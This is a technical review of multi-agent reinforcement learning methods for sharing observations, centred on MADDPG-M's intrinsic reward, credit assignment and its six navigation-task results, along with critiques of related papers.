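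On the four navigation tasks, agent-based sampling scored within 0.7 of the exact version. A second experiment tested larger teams on a task where each agent received a 0 or a 1 and had to decide, after communicating, whether everyone had received the same number. With two agents, all versions got 99% of the maximum reward. With six, the exact version got 98%, agent-based sampling 90%, plain sampling 82%, and the exact version without the social loss 74%.

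A similar calculation could suit MADDPG-M, where broadcasting with three agents means the medium can hold only one of three observations. The action policies are deterministic, so the algorithm would not need to average over joint actions. It could compute how everyone would move under each observation and compare the predicted rewards. However, it would need a new critic trained on task reward and everyone's movements, because the existing action critics predict the intrinsic reward, which does not distinguish true landmark positions from false ones. The calculation would also have to cover all five steps of a hold, because a shared observation affects more than the next movement.

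### Rewarding influence

MACC needs an action critic and access to the receivers' policies. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler measure that leaves out the critic. They reward a sender for changing what the others do. If $z_i$ is agent $i$'s message, its influence reward is

$$I_i = \sum_{j \neq i} D_{\text{KL}}\left[\, p(a_j \mid z_i, o_j)\; \|\; p(a_j \mid o_j) \,\right].$$

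The first probability is agent $j$'s behaviour after receiving the message, and the second is its average behaviour over the messages that $i$ might have sent. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ. If the receiver goes left half the time on average but 90% of the time after this message, the sender's reward is about 0.37.

The reward would be the same if left were the wrong way. Jaques and colleagues argue that this need not be a problem, because the receivers' action policies learn only from the environment's reward. A receiver should therefore learn to ignore misleading messages, so that only useful information continues to influence it.

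The experiments used two games, Cleanup and Harvest, in which agents collect apples for individual rewards but do better if they cooperate. Agents with the influence reward learned faster than agents whose communication policies used only the environment's reward, and their collective reward was higher for most of training. In Cleanup, the best setting gave the communication policy no environmental reward. Influence was concentrated in a few moments, exceeding an agent's own average in less than 10% of steps. Agents that were more open to influence tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This is consistent with the messages being useful, but a correlation across training runs could also arise because better-trained agents are better at both listening and collecting apples.

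Vanneste and colleagues object that a change in behaviour is not necessarily an improvement. This is especially serious for MADDPG-M because its receivers learn to head for whatever landmarks the medium contains, true or false, so a false observation would influence them about as much as a true one. MADDPG-M would therefore lack the safeguard that Jaques and colleagues rely on, and an influence reward could teach misinformed agents to share.

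Their method for estimating influence without access to the other agents' policies would still be useful. In a further experiment, each agent learned a model that predicted the other agents' actions and used it to estimate its own influence. Vanneste and colleagues suggest that MACC could use learned models in the same way.

### Giving credit for what a teammate learns

The methods so far evaluate a message by how receivers act on it now, but its main benefit may be what they learn from it. *Learning Hierarchical Teaching Policies for Cooperative Agents* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for agents that teach each other. In its method, hierarchical multiagent teaching (HMAT), a teacher can suggest a new sub-goal to a student every five steps to speed up the team's learning. It is hard to tell which advice helped, because the student's neural network learns from random batches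 that mix experiences from many times.

HMAT isolates the effect by training temporary copies:

1. The agents advise each other for one episode.
2. The algorithm copies their current task policies and trains the copies briefly, using only experience from that episode. The copies then practise without advice, and their total reward becomes the teachers' reward.
3. The original policies learn from all the stored experience, including the practice.

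The copies never train on experience from earlier episodes, so that experience can't affect the comparison in the second stage. Kim and colleagues checked the measure against how closely the students' actions matched those of a trained expert, and found a correlation of 0.946.

HMAT was tested on tasks in which two agents must push a box together. Learning speed was measured by the area under the learning curve, where higher is better. With one box, HMAT scored 458, compared with 427 for the same agents without teaching. With two boxes, it scored 5,032, compared with 4,288. An earlier teaching method that didn't isolate the effect of advice did worse than no teaching, scoring 265 and 2,820 with the same kind of hierarchical agents. These scores include the practice episodes, of which there are two for every episode with advice.

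Kim and colleagues also tried subtracting the students' performance before the advice, but this did slightly worse, at 417 and 4,758. They don't explain why, but subtracting a second noisy measurement can add more noise than it removes, so a before-and-after comparison isn't always a better training signal.

A similar method for sharing could train copies of the receivers' action policies with the gifted agent's observation in the medium, then test them. Unlike students, receivers would also need the shared observation during the test, because they can't learn the landmarks' positions permanently. This would show whether an observation becomes valuable after receivers practice using it, which neither $K_i$ nor MACC measures directly.

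### Removing one member of the team

Credit assignment has also become a problem in training teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains pairs of language models to solve mathematics problems. A "Thinker" writes some reasoning, and a "Solver" reads it and gives the final answer. If both receive the same reward for a correct answer, the Thinker gets credit even when the Solver would have succeeded alone.

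Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization (CCPO) therefore asks the Solver to answer without the Thinker's message as well. The Thinker's credit is the difference between the two rewards,

$$\Delta = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\text{Solver alone}}.$$

The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a Thinker gets 1 if it turns a wrong answer into a correct one, 0 if it is redundant, and −1 if it misleads the Solver. The Solver can't be credited this way because there is no answer without it, so its reward combines the joint and solo results.

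Li and colleagues trained four models with CCPO and, for comparison, with a shared reward. On MATH500, a test similar to the training problems, CCPO raised accuracy in all four, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. It did better in 13 of the 18 comparisons across all five tests, but the results varied widely. On AMC23, a small set of competition problems, CCPO raised one model's score from 42.5% to 52.5% and lowered another's from 57.5% to 45.0%. With a different training algorithm, CCPO lowered one model's MATH500 score from 87.0% to 84.4%. Each result comes from a single training run, and CCPO used extra computation for the solo answers, so the evidence for an advantage is fairly weak.

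Li and colleagues also tested whether the Solvers used the Thinker's messages by removing the Thinker from three trained pairs. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 61.0% to 56.4%, from 53.4% to 52.0% and from 77.6% to 76.0%. The Solvers were therefore using the messages, though two of them gained less than two percentage points from doing so.

Removing one agent at a time can give misleading results in larger teams. If two agents share the same true landmark positions, removing either makes no difference, so both get zero credit and may learn to stop sharing. Agents can also get too much credit. In the earlier example, three teammates' messages together raise an agent's accuracy by 0.01, but any two of them don't raise it at all. Removing any one teammate loses the whole gain, so each gets credit for 0.01 and the total is three times the actual benefit.

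The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, avoids this by averaging an agent's contribution over the different groups of teammates it could join. It would split the credit equally in both examples. But it can require a result for every possible subset of the team, or 1,024 subsets with ten agents, so Li and colleagues removed one agent at a time instead.

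## A separate reward for the action policies

If MADDPG-M's action policies learned from the task reward, as its communication policies do, neither set of policies could learn until the other had. While the medium holds false landmark positions, an agent can't learn from the task reward to approach the positions it is shown, because the reward depends on where the landmarks really are. And a communication policy can't learn that true positions are worth sharing until the receivers have learned to use them.

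Kilinc and Montana break this circular dependence by giving the action policies a different reward. At every step, the training program computes an intrinsic reward $q_i$, which is higher the closer agent $i$ is to the landmark positions shown in the medium, whether those positions are true or false. The action policies learn only from $q_i$, and the communication policies learn only from the accumulated task reward $K_i$. Agents can therefore start learning to reach the positions they are shown before the communication policies have learned what to share. Once agents can reach them, sharing true positions leads to more task reward than sharing false ones.

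### When the two rewards disagree

Suppose an agent is at position 0 on a line. The true landmark is at 3, but the medium shows it at −2. Each reward is minus the distance to the relevant landmark after the agent's move:

| Move | Intrinsic reward (landmark shown at −2) | Extrinsic reward (true landmark at 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Half a unit left | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| None | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| Half a unit right | −2.5 | −2.5 |

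The intrinsic reward favours moving left and the extrinsic reward favours moving right. In another episode the positions might be reversed, so an agent trained on the extrinsic reward would not learn any consistent response to a false position. The intrinsic reward always favours going where the medium shows a landmark.

An agent that has learned this ends up at −2 and earns a task reward of −5 per step. If the medium had shown the true position, the agent would have ended up at 3 and earned 0. Over a hold of five steps, the two sharing decisions differ by 25 in total task reward, which is a clear signal for the communication policies. If the agent had stayed near its starting point, it would have earned about −3 per step in both cases.

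The drawback is that the agents learn to rely completely on the medium. An agent that follows a false position does worse than one that stays put. If a misinformed agent's observation is in the medium, the intrinsic reward even encourages the gifted agent to head for false landmarks, although its own observation shows the true ones. Only the communication policies can correct this mistake.

Kilinc and Montana describe the intrinsic reward as a distance and don't mention collisions. The function that computes it receives all the agents' observations, so it could include a collision penalty. If it doesn't, nothing trains the action policies to avoid collisions, because they learn only from the intrinsic reward.

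### Not an exploration bonus

"Intrinsic reward" more often means a bonus for exploring. For example, an agent might receive a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ the $n$th time it enters a state, or 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. *Coordinated Exploration via Intrinsic Rewards for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) combines bonuses of this kind with the extrinsic reward, using a weight $\beta$. It trains several sets of policies on different bonuses and learns which set earns the most extrinsic reward.

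MADDPG-M's intrinsic reward replaces the extrinsic reward for the action policies instead of adding to it. It also doesn't decrease as places become familiar. The algorithm explores by adding random noise to both the movements and the willingness values.

### From goals to shared observations

The two-level design comes from *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan et al., 2016). In its method, hierarchical DQN (h-DQN), a "meta-controller" learns from the extrinsic reward which goals to pick, and a "controller" learns from an intrinsic reward how to reach them.

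h-DQN was tested on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb down ladders and cross a room to fetch a key worth 100 points, then open a door worth 300. A standard deep Q-network (DQN), which learns the value of each basic action, scored 0 because it almost never reached the key. The best earlier system averaged 4.16. With objects such as ladders, doors and the key as possible goals, h-DQN learned to earn about 400 points per episode. The controller first practised on random goals for about 2.3 million steps, then both levels trained together for another 2 million.

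*Federated Control with Hierarchical Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applied a similar scheme to several agents. A meta-controller sets a constraint for two controllers with separate databases. The controllers exchange messages for a fixed number of turns and receive an intrinsic reward if they find a valid schedule.

The contents of MADDPG-M's medium resemble a goal because they are an input to the lower policy, stay fixed for several steps and determine the lower policy's reward. But a shared observation differs from a goal in several ways:

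- **It can be false.** A goal is only more or less useful. Reaching a ladder earns no points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but it is still a good goal because it leads to the key. A false landmark position leads nowhere useful.
- **The communication policies can't invent it.** They can only choose among the observations that the agents happen to have. If no agent observes the true landmarks, no choice will help.
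- **It doesn't define success.** "Reach the key" specifies what the controller should do. An observation contains several positions and a velocity, and someone has to decide which of them the agent should approach.

The levels can also belong to separate agents. In *Learning to Guide and to Be Guided in the Architect-Builder Problem* (2021), an "architect" guides a "builder" through messages with no preset meaning, and the builder receives no reward. The paper argues that one physical agent can't adjust another's learning algorithm and can only influence what it observes. This problem doesn't arise for MADDPG-M in simulation, because the training program has access to the medium and computes every agent's intrinsic reward. Robots that learned outside a simulator would each have to compute that reward themselves.

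### A manager that sets its workers' rewards

*Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) uses a related design called FMH. One agent, the manager, learns from the task reward. It sends messages to the other agents, the workers, and a fixed rule turns each message into a reward for the worker that receives it. For example, message 5 might reward a worker for approaching landmark 5. Workers can compute this reward from the message and their own observations.

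FMH has the same circular problem, because a manager will undervalue a good goal if its workers can't yet reach it. Ahilan and Dayan therefore first trained the workers for 10,000 episodes while an untrained manager sent messages. They also made the manager repeat each message for eight steps, since an untrained manager's messages would otherwise keep changing. Without repetition, FMH did about as well as MADDPG, and repeating each message even once improved it greatly. Repetition did not help MADDPG.

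Their first task was a larger version of Lowe and colleagues' speaker–listener task, with the speaker as manager. These are the final rewards per episode, divided by the number of listeners. The last column is for agents that simply go to the centre of the landmarks:

| Listeners | Landmarks | FMH | MADDPG | DDPG | Going to the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 | −17.28 |
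| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 | −19.56 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 | −18.95 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 | −18.95 |

FMH and MADDPG performed equally well on the smallest task, but only FMH still worked well with many landmarks or listeners. In a second task, three workers had to cover three targets among six landmarks, and only the manager could tell which were targets. FMH covered more than twice as many targets as MADDPG and had less than a quarter as many collisions. Workers received collision penalties directly, as well as the rewards set by the manager.

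The comparison favours FMH because Ahilan and Dayan defined what every message meant, while MADDPG's agents had to work this out. Ahilan and Dayan also chose the agent with the important information as the manager. MADDPG-M's agents have to learn which of them are well informed, and MADDPG-M trains both levels together, without a separate practice phase.

### The training loop

At the start of each hold, the agents fill the medium as described earlier. After every step, the program adds the task rewards to $K$, computes the intrinsic rewards and stores the step in the action policies' replay buffer. At the end of the hold, it stores the whole hold in a separate buffer for the communication policies.

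The two buffers contain different information:

| | Action buffer $\mathcal{D}_\mu$ | Communication buffer $\mathcal{D}_\nu$ |
|---|---|---|
| One entry | $(o, m, a, q, o')$ | $(o, c, K, o'')$ |
| Covers | One step | One hold |
| Reward | Intrinsic | Accumulated extrinsic |
| Critic's inputs | One agent's observation, shared observation and movement | All agents' observations and willingness values |

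Here $o'$ contains the observations one step later, and $o''$ contains those at the end of the hold. The action buffer leaves out the task reward, and the communication buffer leaves out the movements.

The action critic is decentralised, so it learns from agent $i$'s data alone. It minimises the squared difference between its prediction $Q_i^\mu(o_i, m_i, a_i)$ and the target

$$y_i = q_i + \gamma\, Q_i^{\mu\prime}\big(o'_i, m_i, \mu'_i(o'_i, m_i)\big),$$

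where the primes on $Q$ and $\mu$ mark the target networks. The action policy then follows the deterministic policy gradient given earlier, with $m_i$ as an extra input to both the policy and the critic.

The target keeps the same $m_i$ even when the medium is about to change, just as the target in h-DQN keeps the goal fixed. The action critic therefore predicts how well the agent would do if it could indefinitely pursue the landmarks it is shown. This prediction doesn't depend on the communication policies, so old entries in the action buffer remain useful when the agents change what they share. Teammates' movements can still make the data outdated, for example if the intrinsic reward includes collisions.

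For each agent in turn, the algorithm updates the action critic, the action policy, the communication critic and the communication policy, in that order. It then moves the target networks slightly towards the current ones. Kilinc and Montana update the networks after every 100 new samples, using batches of 1,024. With 25-step episodes, this gives one round every four episodes, or 25,000 rounds in total. If both levels follow this schedule, the algorithm uses each step about 10 times on average but each hold about 51 times, because there are only a fifth as many holds. The communication policies would then depend much more on reusing old data.

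### What the designer has to know

The main objection to this method is that someone has to write the intrinsic reward. To compute the distance from agent $i$ to a landmark shown in the medium, the designer has to specify which numbers in the shared observation are the sender's position $p_k$ and which are the landmark's relative position $\ell_k$. The distance is then $|p_k + \ell_k - p'_i|$, where $p'_i$ is agent $i$'s new position. The designer also has to know that getting closer is good and, in the unicasting tasks, which landmark belongs to which agent. So only the communication policies learn from task reward alone.

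This knowledge does not include which observations are true. The intrinsic reward treats true and false positions alike, so the agents still have to learn what to share. The designer of a simulation normally has the formula for the task reward, so the intrinsic reward can be the reward that an agent *would* receive if the shared observation were true. The landmark tasks suit this approach because their observations contain the positions used in the formula.

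The right reward is less clear when an observation doesn't describe a destination. In cooperative driving, one car might warn another about ice on the road. The second car should drive more carefully, but there is no distance for it to reduce. Tasks whose reward comes from passengers' ratings are also difficult, because the designer has no formula to apply to the shared observation.

Distance can be a poor guide even when it is easy to compute. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2019) points out that the distance between the numerical representations of two states may not reflect how hard it is to get from one to the other. In a maze, for example, a landmark just behind a wall may be a long walk away. Still, according to *S3* (2026), which presents a method for choosing stable subgoals, most reward shaping in hierarchical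 methods is for the lower level and uses the negative distance to the subgoal.

Potential-based shaping adds rewards without changing which policies are best. The designer gives every state a score $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. This guarantee doesn't cover MADDPG-M, which replaces the task reward rather than adding to it. When the medium is wrong, the best policy for the intrinsic reward is, by design, a bad one for the task.

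It is also uncertain how much the intrinsic reward contributes, since Kilinc and Montana don't report a test without it. A simple calculation suggests that the circular problem may not be absolute. Suppose the medium initially holds true positions a third of the time, which is what random sharing among three agents would produce. Consider one landmark on a line, and let its true and false positions vary independently around the centre with variance $\sigma^2$. If an agent goes a fraction $w$ of the way from the centre to the position shown, its average squared distance from the true landmark is

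$$\sigma^2\left(1 - \tfrac{2}{3}w + w^2\right).$$

This is smallest at $w = 1/3$. An agent rewarded for reducing the squared distance to the true landmark would therefore learn to go a third of the way. The difference in reward between sharing true and false positions is $2w\sigma^2$, so it would be a third as large as with an agent that goes all the way. The communication policies would still have a signal, though a weaker one. We would need an experiment to find out whether they could learn from it in practice, with three landmarks and noisy movements.

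### Alternatives to a hand-written reward

A language model can write the reward. *LERO* (2025) uses one to generate both rewards and improved observations for agents that observe only part of the environment. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) derives separate rewards for the upper and lower levels from a person's written specification.

*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) shows how such rewards can go wrong. The paper uses *Overcooked*, a game in which two chefs prepare and deliver soup. A chef earns the game's built-in shaping reward for picking up any cooked soup, even one that nobody ordered. Agents trained with this reward delivered 407 soups in 150 episodes, all of them invalid. Most contained one onion instead of three.

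In Urgun and Gungor's method, a language model revises the reward using measurements of which actions it encourages and which agents it credits. In a kitchen task where one chef has to pass ingredients to the other, the average score was 87.2, compared with 65.6 for a hand-written reward. However, the experiment had only five training runs, and the 95% interval for the improvement ran from −8.8 to 50.3. The designers also had to choose the measurements for each task, so the method still depended on their knowledge of the task.

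The lower level's reward could instead come from what the upper level has learned. Li, Tang and colleagues do this in a single-agent method called HAAR, where the lower level's reward is the upper level's advantage, meaning how much better things went than expected. In MADDPG-M's notation, the reward for each step of a hold would be

$$\frac{K_i + \gamma V_i(o'') - V_i(o)}{C},$$

where $V_i$ is the communication level's prediction of future task reward. If it predicted −15 and the hold plus the discounted prediction for later holds came to −10, each of the five steps would earn a reward of 1. This requires no knowledge of landmarks or distances. HAAR reached a success rate of almost 100% in a maze where an algorithm without a hierarchy almost always failed. Marzi and colleagues adopted a similar reward for HiMPo because hand-written rewards create extra work for the designer and can make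 the levels harder to train together.

For MADDPG-M, this reward would bring back the circular problem. An agent that followed false positions would usually do worse than expected and learn to rely less on the medium. HAAR's upper level also has to make useful predictions early in training, so HAAR starts with movement skills that the agent has already practised. A team with such skills would still have to learn which landmarks to approach.

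*LIIR* (Du, Han et al., 2019) learns an intrinsic reward function for each agent, adjusting it so that training on it increases the team's reward. The function doesn't have to be written by hand, but the algorithm still has to work out from the team's reward which adjustments help.

Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, keep the hand-written reward but change the upper level's objective. Their manager can't tell whether a goal was bad or the worker was simply unable to reach it. They therefore add the worker's expected return $\eta_w$ to the manager's own:

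$$\eta'_m = \eta_m + \lambda \eta_w.$$

In a task where a simulated four-legged robot collects apples and avoids bombs, this raised the best return from 3.04 to 4.10 with $\lambda = 0.01$. Larger weights could slow or stop learning.

The same change could be harmful in MADDPG-M. In the example on the line, the false landmark is two units from the agent and the true one is three units away, so the false one gives a higher intrinsic return. The communication policies would then have an incentive to share nearby landmarks instead of true ones. Kreidieh and colleagues also pass gradients from the worker to the manager through the goal. In MADDPG-M, the medium would block those gradients because it picks the highest willingness value.

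*Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) does not use a distance reward. A planner generates images of subgoals, and a controller tries to reach them. The method keeps only the attempts that succeed at the whole task, then trains the planner on their subgoals and the controller on their actions. A team could learn what to share and how to move in the same way, using its successful episodes. But untrained agents would rarely cover all three landmarks by chance, so they might have very few successes to learn from.

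## Tests on six navigation tasks

Kilinc and Montana tested MADDPG-M on six versions of the landmark task, all with three agents. Three are broadcast tasks with one gifted agent, and three are unicast tasks, in which each agent has its own landmark to reach but observes only one landmark correctly. The tasks also differ in how often the well-informed agent changes:

| | Broadcast | Unicast |
|---|---|---|
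| **Fixed** | The same agent is gifted throughout training | Each agent always observes the same agent's landmark correctly |
| **Alternating** | The gifted agent may change between episodes, and a flag marks it | The landmark that each agent observes correctly may change between episodes |
| **Dynamic** | The agent closest to the centre is gifted, so this can change during an episode | The landmark that each agent observes correctly depends on the agents' distances from the centre |

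The agents trained for 100,000 episodes of 25 steps. Kilinc and Montana then ran 1,000 test episodes, repeated the whole process five times for each method and task, and averaged the results. The score is the total task reward per episode, so −40 means an average of −1.6 per step. Even perfect agents would score below zero because they need time to reach the landmarks.

### The four comparisons

Kilinc and Montana compared MADDPG-M with four other ways of training the agents:

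- **DDPG.** Each agent learns alone from its own observations.
- **MADDPG.** The critics are centralised, but the agents still can't share observations.
- **All observations.** Every policy and every critic receives the observations of all three agents. Kilinc and Montana call this the "Meta-agent".
- **Hard-coded sharing.** The program always puts the right observation in the medium, using knowledge of the task that the agents don't have. The agents only have to learn how to move.

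DDPG and MADDPG show how well agents can do without sharing, and hard-coded sharing shows roughly how well they can do when someone else makes the sharing decisions. All the methods used small neural networks, with two layers of 64 units for each policy and two layers of 128 units for each critic.

The discount factor was 0.85 for every method in every task, except that MADDPG-M used 0.8 in the fixed broadcast, alternating unicast and dynamic unicast tasks. Lowe and colleagues had used 0.95 for the original task, but Kilinc and Montana don't report trying any value other than 0.85 for the baselines, so MADDPG-M may have had a small advantage.

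### The scores

These are the mean scores, with standard deviations:

| Task | DDPG | MADDPG | All observations | Hard-coded sharing | MADDPG-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed broadcast | −56.00 ± 8.96 | −54.00 ± 7.43 | −39.95 ± 4.50 | −39.26 ± 4.45 | −39.73 ± 5.09 |
| Alternating broadcast | −56.50 ± 8.51 | −58.67 ± 8.90 | −51.42 ± 7.70 | −43.44 ± 5.92 | −43.34 ± 7.29 |
| Dynamic broadcast | −60.66 ± 8.68 | −63.44 ± 9.88 | −60.98 ± 8.82 | −41.25 ± 5.24 | −43.91 ± 7.75 |
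| Fixed unicast | −87.02 ± 14.21 | −79.47 ± 12.99 | −45.09 ± 6.58 | −51.57 ± 7.03 | −48.16 ± 7.02 |
| Alternating unicast | −82.35 ± 19.50 | −76.60 ± 17.72 | −52.73 ± 6.73 | −54.34 ± 10.61 | −50.55 ± 8.50 |
| Dynamic unicast | −71.63 ± 14.41 | −70.15 ± 14.07 | −61.39 ± 12.22 | −53.20 ± 8.54 | −57.53 ± 8.50 |

MADDPG-M did much better than DDPG and MADDPG in every task. MADDPG did better than DDPG in four tasks and worse in two, so a centralised critic did not make up for the lack of shared observations.

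MADDPG-M's results against all-observation agents were more mixed. It was 17 points ahead in the dynamic broadcast task and 8 points ahead in the alternating one. The two were practically equal in the fixed broadcast task, and the all-observation agents did better in the fixed unicast task, scoring −45.09 against MADDPG-M's −48.16. If the right sender never changes, selective sharing seems to help little or not at all, at least with three agents and no penalty for sending messages.

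The smaller differences are hard to judge because Kilinc and Montana don't state whether the standard deviations are across episodes or across training runs. A standard deviation of 7 across episodes would make the average of 1,000 episodes accurate to about 0.2. A standard deviation of 7 across five training runs would leave an uncertainty of about 3, as large as the gap in the fixed unicast task. The 17-point gap is convincing in either case, but the 8-point gap is less convincing if the standard deviations are across training runs.

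Hard-coded sharing isn't a strict upper bound either, although Kilinc and Montana describe it as an empirical one. MADDPG-M scored higher in three of the six tasks, by 0.10 in alternating broadcast, 3.41 in fixed unicast and 3.79 in alternating unicast. Agents that always receive the right observation still have to learn to move, and they may learn this less well than MADDPG-M's agents. For example, they presumably learned from the task reward, which can be noisier than MADDPG-M's intrinsic reward. They would also have missed the benefit of a frozen medium if the program refreshed theirs at every step. Kilinc and Montana don't specify either detail.

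Another disadvantage of hard-coded sharing in the unicast tasks is that each agent learns where its own landmark is but not where its teammates are going. Kilinc and Montana mention that the agents have to cross to opposite sides of the field in these tasks, which leads to more collisions. An all-observation agent can work out everyone's destination, which may be why it did best in the fixed unicast task.

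### How often the agents shared the right observation

Kilinc and Montana also measured how often MADDPG-M filled the medium in the same way as the hard-coded program. In the unicast tasks, they counted both how often all three slots were right and how often individual slots were:

| Task | Whole medium right | Chance level | Individual slots right | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed broadcast | 99.98% | 33% | – | – |
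| Alternating broadcast | 99.54% | 33% | – | – |
| Dynamic broadcast | 88.82% | 33% | – | – |
| Fixed unicast | 96.89% | 3.7% | 96.96% | 33% |
| Alternating unicast | 47.43% | 3.7% | 49.30% | 33% |
| Dynamic unicast | 28.98% | 3.7% | 64.23% | 33% |

The communication policies learned something in every task. The broadcast results are particularly good evidence for the method because the agents never received direct feedback about what they shared.

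A rough calculation can test whether the accuracies explain the scores. Suppose that agents do as well as with hard-coded sharing when the medium is right, and as badly as MADDPG agents when it is wrong. In the dynamic broadcast task, their expected score would be

$$0.8882 \times (-41.25) + 0.1118 \times (-63.44) = -43.73,$$

and the actual score was −43.91. The same calculation comes within half a point in the other two broadcast tasks. So in these tasks, what MADDPG-M loses compared with hard-coded sharing seems to come almost entirely from sharing the wrong observation, not from worse movement.

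In the dynamic unicast task, the calculation with individual slots gives −59.26, close to the actual −57.53. The 28.98% figure therefore makes the result look worse than it is, since most agents had the observation they needed most of the time, even though all three rarely had it at once. If each slot were right 64.23% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be right 26.5% of the time, close to the actual 28.98%.

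The results on the alternating unicast task are much more puzzling. The whole medium was right almost as often as individual slots were, so the agents got either everything right or nearly everything wrong. They would produce this pattern if the task alternated between two arrangements with no slot in common and they always used the same one. Kilinc and Montana don't say how many arrangements there were, and they mention a flag only for the broadcast version.

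But the score doesn't fit this explanation. Agents with only 49.30% of their slots right should have scored about −65.6. They scored −50.55, which is better than agents whose slots were always right. Perhaps some arrangements that counted as wrong still gave the agents the positions they needed. Kilinc and Montana don't discuss the discrepancy, and until someone explains it, this task is weak evidence that the agents learned what to share.

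The learning curves for the dynamic broadcast task are more informative. The agents started getting better at reaching the landmarks in the medium while they were still often sharing the wrong observation. Their sharing decisions improved as their movements did, which is how the intrinsic reward was supposed to work.

### Why agents with all the observations did badly

All-observation agents scored −39.95 when the gifted agent was fixed, −51.42 when it changed between episodes and −60.98 when it could change at any time. In the last case they did no better than DDPG agents, which received nothing from their teammates.

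The agents failed despite having enough information. In the alternating broadcast task, the three observations include the flag. In the dynamic broadcast task, they include every agent's position, which is enough to work out who is closest to the centre. An all-observation policy could therefore copy MADDPG-M exactly, by calculating which observation the medium would hold and moving accordingly. It wouldn't need memory, because the current observations show who is gifted.

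More likely, the policy was hard to learn. With a fixed gifted agent, a network can learn to give the false landmark positions no weight. With a flag, it has to use one input to determine which others to ignore. In the dynamic task, it has to calculate three distances and compare them before it can pick the right positions. Scores fall as the tasks get harder in this way.

The networks were also small for this job. An agent's observation in the original task contains 14 numbers, according to *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018): two for its velocity, two for its position, four for its teammates' positions and six for the landmarks. If Kilinc and Montana's observations have the same format, a policy that receives every agent's observation gets 42 numbers, including 12 false landmark coordinates and six true ones, while MADDPG-M's action policy gets 28.

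The medium does this selection for MADDPG-M's action policies, so they don't have to learn it. MADDPG-M also has two policy networks per agent, with about 11,500 adjustable weights in total, compared with about 7,200 for an all-observation policy. And its action policies learn from a reward written for them. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of sharing less. A fairer test would give the all-observation agents a larger network, or one with a built-in way of selecting inputs. Longer training alone might not help, since Kilinc and Montana trained every method until it converged.

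Some evidence suggests that extra input can be unhelpful even when it is accurate. *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (2026) tested a version of MADDPG that uses, for each agent, data from only that agent and its two nearest neighbours. In a cooperative task, it earned at least as much reward as full MADDPG at every team size tested. In a chase task, it did no better than full MADDPG.

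### What later researchers tested

Kilinc and Montana's paper doesn't link to any code, and there seems to be no published independent rerun of the six tasks. The closest are two papers on a rival method, FT-Attn, in which each agent's critic learns how much weight to give each teammate's observation. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Attention-based Fault-tolerant Approach for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, compared FT-Attn with MADDPG-M on the three broadcast tasks. Gu, Geng and Lan (2021), in *Attention-Based Fault-Tolerant Approach for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, extended the tests.

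FT-Attn scored −42.48 in the dynamic broadcast task, slightly better than MADDPG-M's −43.91, and gave the gifted agent the highest weight 91.76% of the time. These papers don't confirm the 2018 results for three agents, because their scores for MADDPG-M and all four baselines were almost certainly copied from Kilinc and Montana. The scores match to the last digit, including the standard deviations. FT-Attn's score in the alternating task changed from −42.75 in the first paper to −43.30 in the second, with the same standard deviation and no explanation.

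FT-Attn's results have a more basic problem. Gu and colleagues describe an algorithm in which only the critic receives information from teammates, and each agent chooses its movements from its own observation. An agent that receives only false landmark positions couldn't do so well then, however good its critic was. Either the description is incomplete, or the trained agents received more information than it suggests.

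The experiments with five agents are more useful, because Kilinc and Montana's paper had no such results to copy. Gu and colleagues used five landmarks, kept the same agents gifted throughout and varied how many agents observed false positions:

| Agents with false positions | MADDPG | All observations | MADDPG-M | FT-Attn | Hard-coded sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −72.50 | −66.31 | −66.73 | −65.20 | −64.92 |
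| 2 | −72.83 | −66.98 | −66.89 | −66.25 | −65.89 |
| 3 | −72.79 | −67.92 | −67.13 | −66.68 | −66.14 |
| 4 | −72.68 | −69.73 | −66.95 | −67.00 | −66.42 |

MADDPG-M again did clearly better than MADDPG. It beat the all-observation agents by 2.78 when four out of five agents were misinformed, but lost to them by 0.42 when only one was. This makes sense because filtering should matter most when most observations are false. The standard deviations are mostly between 5 and 8, so the differences between the best methods may not be meaningful.

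Gu and colleagues also tested a task in which three predators chase a faster prey and only one predator observes the prey's true position. In both the alternating and dynamic versions, FT-Attn's predators did better against the prey trained with MADDPG-M than MADDPG-M's own predators. Each result comes from only 30 test runs.

Other researchers built new methods for similar problems. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-agent Fault-tolerant Reinforcement Learning with Noisy Environments*, used an unreliable version of the navigation task and published their code. According to Gu and colleagues, this method adds a way for each agent to detect its own errors. *A collaboration of multi-agent model using an interactive interface* gives each agent one policy for collaboration and another for behaviour, much like MADDPG-M's two levels, but the agents influence each other through a single number.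 Both papers extend the work on noisy observations, but neither checks the original results.

### What remains untested

The most important missing experiment is still one without the intrinsic reward, in which both levels of MADDPG-M would learn from the task reward. Giving the baselines a comparable reward would also help, for example by training the hard-coded agents on the distance to the landmarks in their medium.

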